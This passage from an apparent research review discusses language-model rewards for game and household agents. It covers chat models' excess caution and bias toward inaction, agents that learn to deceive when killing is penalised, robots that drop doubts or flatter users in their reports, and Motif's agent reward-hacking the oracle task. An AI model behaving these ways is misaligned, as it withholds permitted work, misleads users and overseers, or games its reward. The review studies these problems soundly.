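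Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that training on human ratings may make a model overly cautious or judgmental if the raters lack precise instructions. The researchers had a language model grade answers against explicit rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and used the grades directly as reward. This method scored 97.1 on a measure of safety behaviour that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The equivalent for a game is a prompt that states which acts are legal, which of those the user still wants to avoid, and that the characters are fictional.

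### A preference for doing nothing

People judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful inaction, which *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* calls the action–omission effect. The paper says the effect is difficult to measure in classic dilemmas because saving more people requires an action, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Someone who does nothing may be obeying a rule against killing or may simply prefer not to act.

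Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that chat models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They first gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that they did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so obedience to rules is an unlikely explanation. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

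A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models leaned toward "no" under either wording, so rewording a dilemma reversed their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the figures.

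| Measure | People | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it required action | about half | about half |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing | about half | 99.25% on average |
| Difference between "yes" and "no" in the Reddit dilemmas | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

Such results depend on the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". For this reason, they reject earlier conclusions about models' morals. The preference for inaction is harder to dismiss because it appeared with several models and ways of prompting. Its size could still differ a lot in a prompt that compares two game captions, so a designer has to measure it there.

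The bias toward "no" matters most for yes/no rewards like the one Kwon and colleagues used. Suppose the model should say with probability q that a behaviour meets the objective, but the bias lowers the probability of any "yes" by b. Asking "Does this meet the objective?" and rewarding "yes" then gives an expected reward of q − b. Asking "Does this fail the objective?" gives "yes" with probability 1 − q − b, so rewarding "no" gives q + b. Averaging the two rewards gives q, which removes the bias if b is the same for both questions.

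A preference for inaction needs more care, because an agent can choose inaction at every step and be rewarded each time. Suppose winning ends the game and earns 1 at step 3, while each step of waiting earns 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, winning is worth 0.73, but waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1, so the agent will wait. If each wait produced the same message, Motif's count correction would reduce the total for waiting to at most about 0.12, and the agent would pursue the win instead.

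A small change to the scene can separate the penalty for harm from the bonus for inaction. Suppose the agent wins by flooding a tunnel. Let g be the reward for progress, h the deduction for harming the guard, and i the bonus for doing nothing. The last column gives invented measurements of the reward for flooding the tunnel minus the reward for keeping it dry.

| Scene | Formula | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
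| The guard is in the tunnel, and the agent must open a valve to flood it | g − h − i | −2 |
| The guard is in the tunnel, and it floods unless the agent closes the valve | g − h + i | 1 |
| The tunnel is empty, and the agent must open the valve | g − i | 1 |

Half the difference between the first two gaps gives i = 1.5. The third gap then gives g = 2.5, so h = 3. Removing the preference for inaction would raise the first gap only to −0.5, so the agent still wouldn't flood the tunnel. The designer would also have to tell the judge that harming the guard is part of the game.

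### Is chat tuning the source?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat model showed strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no". Since Centaur did not, fine-tuning alone is not enough to produce these biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

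This is good evidence about answers to dilemmas, but it comes from one family of models and doesn't identify which part of chat tuning is responsible. It also doesn't show that the biases affect an agent trained on the models' labels. No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent once on a base model's labels and once on its chat version's. Klissarov and colleagues compared Llama 2 models of different sizes, which doesn't answer this question.

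Motif would be convenient for comparing a base model with a chat model, because its 500,000 pairs of messages can be relabelled. Both models should get the same worked examples, since base models follow instructions poorly. The experimenter could first take each label from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", so that no pair is lost to a refusal. A second run would use the models' written answers, which could include refusals. If the chat model's agents attacked less only in the second run, refusals would be the cause. If they attacked less in both runs, the chat model's preferences would be at least part of the cause. Attacks on monsters, pets and peaceful characters should be counted separately, since a user may want caution about only some of them.

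### Giving a game agent a conscience

Some researchers have deliberately added moral judgment to game agents. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 text adventures by Infocom. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and marking morally relevant events, rating the degree of each from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3 and theft 2. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by this standard.

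The researchers then gave an agent an "artificial conscience", a RoBERTa language model trained on people's moral judgments of short scenarios. The model scores how immoral the agent's next action is, based on a sentence such as "I steal the lamp." If the score exceeds a threshold, the method subtracts 10 from the agent's estimate of the action's value, which effectively bans the action. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward, and repeated both methods using the correct labels from the source code in place of the model's scores.

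| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language model, reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Language model, near-ban | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Correct labels, reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Correct labels, near-ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The language model's near-ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its tables don't support that figure. The results with correct labels show that better moral judgment would help a lot. The RoBERTa model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

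The small loss of points is only weak reassurance, because these agents earned under 4% of the available points, even though they started from five different places in each game. The expert walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm and still have an immorality of 14.12, so finishing the games evidently requires some immoral acts. An agent good enough to finish them would lose far more points under a near-ban on such acts.

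MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, also shows this trade-off. Its more than 572,000 scenes come with labels for violations, such as killing and deception, and for attempts to gain power. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original tests, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical limits achieved their goals most often and behaved worst, and that GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran newly trained agents on ten of the games. The scores for violations and power-seeking are relative to random play, which scores 100.

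| Agent | Share of points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on points alone | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained on points, then half steered by classifiers | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B choosing the actions | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |
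| Random play | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |

Using the conscience during training removed about nine tenths of the agent's violations in excess of random play and reduced its points by only 7%. Steering, which needs no retraining, mixes the trained agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier that predicts a particular violation. It removed slightly more violations but reduced points by almost half.

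Mujtaba and colleagues also found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. A reward that penalizes killing more than lying could teach an agent to lie.

Rare harms lead to many false alarms, just as rare successes lead to many undeserved rewards. The classifiers averaged about 89% accuracy, but the data contain only about 100 examples of killing and nearly 20,000 choices without it. A classifier that labeled 90% of each group correctly would catch about 90 of the killings and wrongly flag about 2,000 of the other choices.

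These consciences learned from explicit moral labels, so they show the effect of a moral penalty, not of a chat model's incidental caution. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a chat model directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the moral reasoning of language-model agents from 0 to 4 as they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents train on the game's payoff plus half of a reward based on this score. Claude checks whether the reasoning supports the action and marks down attempts to game the score, but the researchers did not compare its scores with human moral judgments. An agent could therefore learn to write moral arguments that Claude scores highly, even if people would not find them sound.

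### An unrequested constraint or a safeguard

One objection to any such term in a game's reward is that the guard is fictional, the rules allow the attack, and the user asked for a win, so a reward that favours waiting is a distortion. Even the labels in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* show only that an act has a bad aspect, which other considerations may outweigh, and Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

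They argue for a conscience because developers may train future agents on many games before giving them other work, and games often ignore or reward theft and murder. An agent could carry the resulting habits into tasks where the victims are real. A moral judgment that seems out of place in the game would then be worth some lost points. Neither set of game experiments tests whether violence learned in a game carries over to other tasks, and whether human priors make agents safer overall is a larger question.

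The size of the penalty determines which harmful acts an agent gives up. With a penalty of 0.5, an agent will still attack a guard if this earns 5 points two steps later, since those points are worth about 4 after discounting. But it will stop kicking a dog when this earns nothing. The user loses very little, and the agent gets less practice in pointless cruelty. A penalty so large that it nearly bans violence would also stop the attack on the guard, which the agent needs to win. For an agent that will later work among people, however, a fixed penalty may be too weak, because a large enough reward would make it worthwhile to injure someone.

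Mujtaba and colleagues argue that the right constraints depend on the application, and they showed that steering can also reverse the effect of training an agent with a conscience. When they steered agents trained this way toward violations, levels of deception, killing and intended harm rose close to those of agents trained on points alone. This helps a user whose game needs a villain, but it also means that anyone who controls the agent can undo the safeguard.

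Users can see and change a moral constraint when it is a separate term with a stated weight, but caution in a chat model's preference labels has no weight they can inspect or adjust. To check for this caution, the designer can set the moral term's weight to zero, tell the judge that attacking is legal, and retrain the agent. If the agent still waits by the gate when attacking would win, the labels may contain a constraint that the user never chose.

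## Values, cultural assumptions and style

Two judges can be equally cautious and still favour different behaviour. Suppose a user asks a robot to help a child get ready for school, and the robot can either tie her shoes or wait while she ties them. Neither choice is harmful, and the request doesn't settle which is better. A judge that gives more weight to care may favour tying the shoes, and one that gives more weight to independence may favour waiting. Most of the evidence that rewards differ in this way comes from reward models for chatbots, which score written answers rather than actions.

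### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. They then ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary by the reward each model gave them. The dictionary sorts words into agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

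Agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models as answers to the positive questions, and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the two averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both sets of ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher set would outrank one from the lower set about 61% of the time.

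Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger in the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. With a second dictionary, words about authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama-based models, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones.

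Model size could have caused some of this difference, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models from which these models were built.

### Two models and the reward between them

One study measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to each of 82 nouns as an answer. The chat and base versions showed the same split between agency and communion, so the split was present before chat tuning.

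The formula for penalised training offers another way to compare two models. It gives the policy π that results from a starting policy π₀ and a reward r. Solving it for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) + constant

This is called an implicit reward. It is high for answers that the second model gives more often than the first. Neither model has to come from the other. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, r is the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. (Christian and colleagues print β where 1/β belongs, which changes the scale but not the ranking.)

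In practice, the logarithm gives too much weight to answers that neither model would ever produce. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the first model's probability for an answer and q is the second's. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 1.

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
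|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 2% | 20% | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| "Love" | 40% | 10% | −1.39 | −0.35 |
| A stray symbol | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.91 | about 0 |

The researchers checked the weighted score by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score recovered those words at least as well as any alternative they tried. They then compared every chat version of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. So size alone doesn't explain the difference, and choosing a larger judge probably won't remove it.

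### How much retraining it takes

Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical data, with one model in each pair built from the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One pair learned from about 77,000 preferences in the Skywork dataset. Other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences in a second dataset.

The gap between the two models depended more on the amount of data than on its source. Training moved the models in opposite directions, raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families".

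The gap between the reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B and the others did not close, and that model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Two models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. That team's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values.

These results matter for agents because designers can use a language model both to write the preference labels and as the starting point for the reward model. Motif's reward model did not start from a language model, so Llama 2's values could reach the agent only through the labels. If a designer fits a Gemma-based reward model to labels from Llama, the reward may reflect some of both models' values. The starting model's values would have the most influence in a project with only a few thousand labels.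 Training the agent could then turn a small preference for tying the child's shoes into a fixed habit.

That last step is a conjecture, because the experiments used one-word answers to very general questions. Earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns, but a high reward for "Love" need not lead to a high reward for tying someone's shoes.

### Padding, confidence and agreement

A reward model's score can also depend on how an answer is written. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa.

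| Tendency | Test | Result | After a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pad the correct solution to a maths problem, then compare it with a wrong one | The older model chose the correct solution more often (84% instead of 50%), but the newer ones chose it 8 to 25 points less often | The newer models' loss shrank to 3 to 6 points |
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average | Almost no fall |
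| Answer order | Move the correct option to a different place in the list | Accuracy changed in all five models | Smaller changes in some models |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model gets right | The models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | No gain without a loss elsewhere |
| Model-specific style | Compare the reward with how typical the text is of each of ten language models | Weak correlations, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Too complex for this method |

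The newer models' bias against padding probably doesn't come from human writing. Their developers selected training data to remove the older bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Trying to remove one bias can leave the opposite bias in the reward.

The correction works on the list of numbers, h, that the reward model computes from a text just before it produces the reward. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged these numbers over padded solutions and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that tracks padding. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

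h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h points in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. α is usually 1, which removes all of it.

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for padding and one for correctness, and the reward is twice the correctness minus the padding. A padded correct answer with h = (3, 1) gets −1, while a concise wrong answer with h = (0, 0) gets 0, so the wrong answer is ranked higher. The padding direction is p = (1, 0), so the correction changes the padded answer's h to (0, 1). This raises its reward to 2, above the wrong answer's 0.

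Removing a direction works when the unwanted feature has a direction of its own. Unwanted agreement with the user doesn't seem to have one, since users are often right and a good reward model should then favour agreement. When the researchers removed the direction for agreement, the models lost useful agreement along with the harmful kind.

The successful corrections did little harm to accuracy. The length correction lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, they were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1% before correction. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, and most of their tests used questions with a known answer.

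### When the agent writes its own report

A reward that favours certain styles can directly affect an agent that writes. When a kitchen robot reports to the user at the end of its shift, "The stove is off" may earn more than "I think the stove is off, but I couldn't see the back burner", even when the second message is the honest one. The robot can then raise its reward by leaving out its doubts. Sycophancy could do similar harm. If the user writes that a leak is under the sink and the robot finds it behind the dishwasher, a reward that favours agreement may still be higher for a report that the leak is under the sink.

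If an agent acts only through physical movement, style can affect its reward only through the captions that describe its actions. If one robot sweeps the floor and another also wipes the table and straightens the chairs, the second robot's caption will probably be longer. A reward model that penalises length could favour the robot that did less, while one with the older bias towards length could encourage pointless extra steps. The designer can reduce both effects by using captions with fixed fields, such as "floor: swept, table: not wiped", so that every outcome takes about the same number of words.

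### Whose norms?

A reward can also contain assumptions about what people consider polite or proper. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people from 65 nations who had answered the World Values Survey. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay. Across 49 nations, the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model resembled its population, with a correlation of −0.70.

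The survey covers subjects such as religion, trust and politics, which may have little bearing on how a robot should act in a kitchen. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, study more relevant norms. Their data contain ratings of 150 scenarios from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each scenario places an everyday behaviour, such as talking or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable each society finds each scenario.

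All four models underestimated the differences between societies, putting them at less than half the size found in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would be another effect of reporting bias. Prompting in the local language helped only a little.

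When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its US estimates. The answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. A judge without cultural information may therefore apply a stereotype of American norms that doesn't fit American users particularly well either. The survey samples were mostly students and not nationally representative, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

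There is less evidence on household tasks. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) covers rules for serving and tidying, such as dealing with hazards before dirty items, and reports that people agreed on some of these rules much more than on others. According to research reviewed in *From Rights to Rites* (2026), people in collectivist settings may see unrequested help at home as care, while people in more individualistic ones may find it intrusive. No comparable study appears to have measured whose norms models apply to personal distance or negotiation. The negotiation experiments with GPT-3 varied the user's preferred style, not the culture.

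### Serving dinner in two homes

Suppose two families each ask a robot to "serve dinner". One family's custom is to serve elders before children, and the other's is to serve children first. The numbers are the values each family places on the same three outcomes.

| Outcome | Elders-first family | Children-first family |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother first | 2 | 0 |
| Whoever sits nearest first | 1 | 1 |
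| Child first | 0 | 2 |

No single ranking can suit both homes, because a reward that favours serving the child first helps in one and is a distortion in the other.

Giving the judge a description of each family's culture may not be enough. Suppose the judge ranks the outcomes correctly for each family but halves the differences between the families, much as the models did in their estimates. For the elders-first family, it then scores serving the grandmother first at 1.5, serving by seat at 1 and serving the child first at 0.5. Suppose also that following either custom takes longer than serving by seat, and that this delay lowers the value by 0.7 for both families and in the judge's scores. The elders-first family still prefers to serve the grandmother first, at 1.3 against 1 for serving by seat. The judge scores that outcome at only 0.8, so the robot learns to serve whoever sits nearest.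 The same arithmetic applies to serving the child first in the other home, so both families get the same service and neither gets the one it wants most.

Stating the rule should work better than naming the culture. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) had language models control a simulated household robot for a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot received the family's rules, such as serving elders before children. The researchers then reversed the rules in 11 episodes and tested seven leading models. When a model had passed an episode under the original rules, it also passed under the reversed rules in 56 of 57 cases.

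The models did better here than on altered riddles and puzzles, perhaps because the robot only had to follow a short rule, not rework a familiar solution. But this result covers only the models' own choices and one family's customs. A model that can follow a reversed rule may still assign the wrong reward to an outcome when it compares two captions.

A rule can also make a judge too rigid. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that models enforced some norms, including those about gifts and privacy, more strictly than people did. Families make exceptions. In an Egyptian example from *The Culture Within* (2026), it is polite to accept a second serving, but the hostess tells her visitor that she would prefer them to decline tonight. Likewise, if the grandmother asks the robot to feed the hungry child first, the robot should do so, and the caption must mention her request so that the judge can see why.

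The caption also has to specify who was served first. "The robot served dinner to four people" describes all three outcomes, so a cultural preference about the order couldn't affect the reward. But naming the culture in the caption is risky, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that most of the reward models they tested relied more on surface features, such as the language of an answer or an explicit cultural label, than on its cultural content. A designer can check for this by keeping the label fixed and changing only who is served first. If the reward hardly changes, the judge is probably responding to the label.

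### From written answers to actions

The studies of reward models by Christian and colleagues, Fein and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all concern text answers. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, went further and trained language models on the rewards, but these models also wrote only text answers. The questions described social situations in which the relevant custom was implicit. The researchers compared a general reward model with one they had trained on cultural preferences.

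| Qwen3-4B | Score on the researchers' own test (1 to 5) | Score on CultureForest, another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.27 | 56.2 |
| Trained on the general reward | 3.52 | 24.0 |
| Trained on the cultural reward | 3.69 | 57.6 |

Training with the general reward improved results on one test and sharply lowered them on the other. Cultural misjudgment may not be the only cause of the drop, since training could also have changed the form or length of the answers. The effect was milder in a simpler comparison, where seven general reward models each selected their top-rated answer from eight for the CultureForest questions. All seven did slightly worse than random selection, while the cultural reward model did better.

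To extend this work to agents, researchers need pairs of actions that complete a task equally well but express different values, such as tying a child's shoes and waiting while she ties them herself. *RobotValues* (2026) offers suitable material because it labels household robots' actions with the values they express, using a standard psychological list. An experimenter could describe both actions in captions of the same form and length, then have Llama and Gemma separately label the better action in each pair. Fitting a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model to each set of labels would give four reward models.

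Training agents on these four rewards in the same simulator would show whether their values come more from the labels or from the language model that the reward model started from. The labels matter more if agents with the same labels behave alike despite different starting models. If agents instead behave alike when they share a starting model, that model has added values beyond those in the labels. A fifth reward model, trained from scratch on one set of labels as in Motif, would show the effect of the labels alone.

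For customs, the same design needs rankings from people in several societies, and preferably from the members of each household. If the agents serve dinner in different orders, the experimenter can compare each order with the one that family wanted. The captions should also use several styles, so that a preference for shorter sentences isn't mistaken for a preference for serving the grandmother first.

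## Do human priors make these agents safer?

Serving dinner in the wrong order does little harm. A stronger claim for inherited priors is that they prevent serious harm, because an agent trained on human-like judgments will avoid things that nobody thought to forbid. The argument has four premises:

1. Most of what users leave unsaid is ordinary human expectation.
2. Language models have learned those expectations.
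3. A language-model reward passes them on to the agent.
4. They survive optimisation, the training that pushes the agent toward ever higher reward.

Each premise can be partly true, and the losses multiply. Suppose 80% of what a user leaves unsaid consists of ordinary expectations, the model has learned 80% of those, the reward reflects 80% of what the model has learned, and the agent learns 80% of what the reward reflects. The agent then respects only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of what the user left unsaid.

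### What an unbroken vase reveals

People leave many wishes unsaid because their surroundings already satisfy them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this observation into a method. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still unbroken, so she has probably been avoiding it.

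Suppose two equally short routes cross the room, and one goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes that route half the time, and the vase has a 1/32 chance of surviving five crossings. If she does care, it almost certainly survives, so an intact vase is about 32 times as likely.

The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes this kind of calculation for every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

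p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

Here θ is a list of weights for what Alice values, such as unbroken vases or apples in a basket. RLSP looks for the θ that best explains s₀. It assumes that Alice nearly always picks the best action when the choice makes a large difference to her reward, and acts almost at random when it makes little difference. The robot then maximises a sum of the inferred reward and the stated one.

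Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three others. One follows only the stated reward, one loses reward for any change to the room, and one loses reward for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

| What the robot has to work out | Stated reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the vase intact | no | yes | yes | yes |
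| A toy train may move but mustn't break | no | no | yes | yes |
| Alice wants apples picked, though the stated reward is zero | no | no | no | yes |
| The robot should use up a battery to keep the train running | no | no | no | yes |
| Alice wants a vase intact that she never walks near | no | yes | yes | no |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP failed to protect the distant vase because that vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase.

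RLSP was also better at inferring prohibitions than tasks when it overestimated how long Alice had been active. A vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that she protects it, but someone who has picked two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much. This is encouraging for the safety argument, which depends mainly on prohibitions.

The experiments used small grid worlds in which the robot knew how everything worked and the researchers had chosen the features it could value. They show that a robot can recover some unstated wishes from the traces of ordinary life, but not that most unstated wishes leave such traces. Shah and colleagues note that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of what they do, so RLSP would not infer the wish. A language model probably would, since people write about needing to breathe. RLSP may do better on routine upkeep,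 because a stove that is off every night is evidence of what people want even if nobody writes about it.

### The lava nobody mentioned

Users also leave things out because they didn't foresee them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She has only dirt, grass and targets in mind, but the robot then meets lava. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

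Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V measures how well the robot does by the true reward in the training environment when it follows the stated reward. A larger β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so V is the same whatever the true reward for lava is. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice not mentioning it, and should remain uncertain.

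The method combines this uncertainty with planning for the worst case. Suppose a direct route earns 5 plus the value of its one patch of lava, and a detour earns 4. If the lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, the direct route might earn only −5, so the robot takes the detour. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new maps, the method steered the robot away from lava that the literal robot entered. It worked even when the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each patch, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

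Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold that Alice hadn't mentioned. Human knowledge could help most here. People write about lava as dangerous and gold as valuable, so a language model could replace the robot's general avoidance of new things with a fairly accurate guess about which ones to avoid.

Not every omission is of this kind. In another version of the simulation, two sensors agree about every terrain in training but disagree about lava, which one reads as grass and the other as a target. The robot stays safe by going only where both sensors report a target. People have no ordinary expectation about which of two sensors to trust, so a language model's common sense might not help. It also wouldn't help with a user who has unusual wishes, such as the film crew that wanted a ransacked kitchen.

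### Knowing the expectations

Language models capture some of what people expect, as Llama 2's low ranking of kicking a kitten showed, but they can still fail to apply it. *SPOC* (2026) had language models plan long robot tasks step by step, and the models often failed completely when the safety requirements were left implicit. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters often scored zero for safe planning even when the prompt stated the requirements. OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model whose score the paper highlights, reached 28%.

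Judging is easier than planning, because a judge only has to recognise a violation after the agent has committed it. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, measured a similar gap with GPT-4 Turbo. The model was right 77% of the time when asked whether a given path through a maze reached the goal. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half of the paths did. When the model had to find a path itself, it succeeded in 10% of mazes, all of which took three moves or fewer. It was therefore a usable but far from reliable judge, and judging whether a path breaks an unstated rule is harder than judging whether it reaches its goal.

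### The mouse that went to the corner

The maze comes from an attempt to use a language-model reward to correct an agent's goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training reward was accurate. The agent here is a mouse that gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner, so the mouse learns to go to that corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in a new maze, the mouse may run to the corner anyway.

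Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to correct this in five steps:

1. They trained the mouse on the ordinary reward for two thirds of a planned 75 million steps.
2. They showed GPT-4 some of 300 recorded runs and asked how the training might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries it pointed out that the mouse couldn't tell the cheese from its location.
3. They put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, recorded 158 runs and formed 1,800 pairs.
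4. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and they fitted a reward model to the averaged labels.
5. They finished training in the original mazes, with this reward model in place of the ordinary reward.

They repeated the experiment, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training. The new reward improved the mouse's results in unfamiliar mazes for seven sizes and matched the ordinary reward for three. The mouse still earned the maximum reward in the original mazes. The improvement was largest for size 4. There was no improvement for size 1 because the cheese was always in the corner, so no reward could separate the two goals. Mixing the two rewards equally removed the benefit for sizes below 4, apparently because the ordinary reward outweighed the new one's rare and mild penalties.

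So preference labels can pass a goal to an agent that has already learned the wrong one. But the prompt told GPT-4 that the mouse should reach the cheese, including in other environments. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can carry a stated goal, while the safety argument depends on it carrying unstated ones. The 158 runs with the cheese elsewhere also contained information that the ordinary training lacked, so a reward model fitted to a simple record of whether each run reached the cheese might have helped just as much. All of this evidence comes from one maze game and one judge.

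Turning a language model's judgments into an agent's reward can also remove prohibitions. Motif's threshold discards the model's disapproval of hurting pets, and Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss of meaning to reduce noise. If the agent is supposed to inherit a sense of what not to do, the discarded scores may be the important ones.

### The oracle that wasn't there

Agents trained with Motif's reward alone played cautiously and prioritised survival, which supports the idea that human expectations can persist under optimisation. The best evidence against this idea comes from the same system. Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent a task reward of 50 for getting near the oracle, a NetHack character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made real progress on the task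 without human demonstrations.

When they watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine instead:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse.
3. While hallucinating, find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
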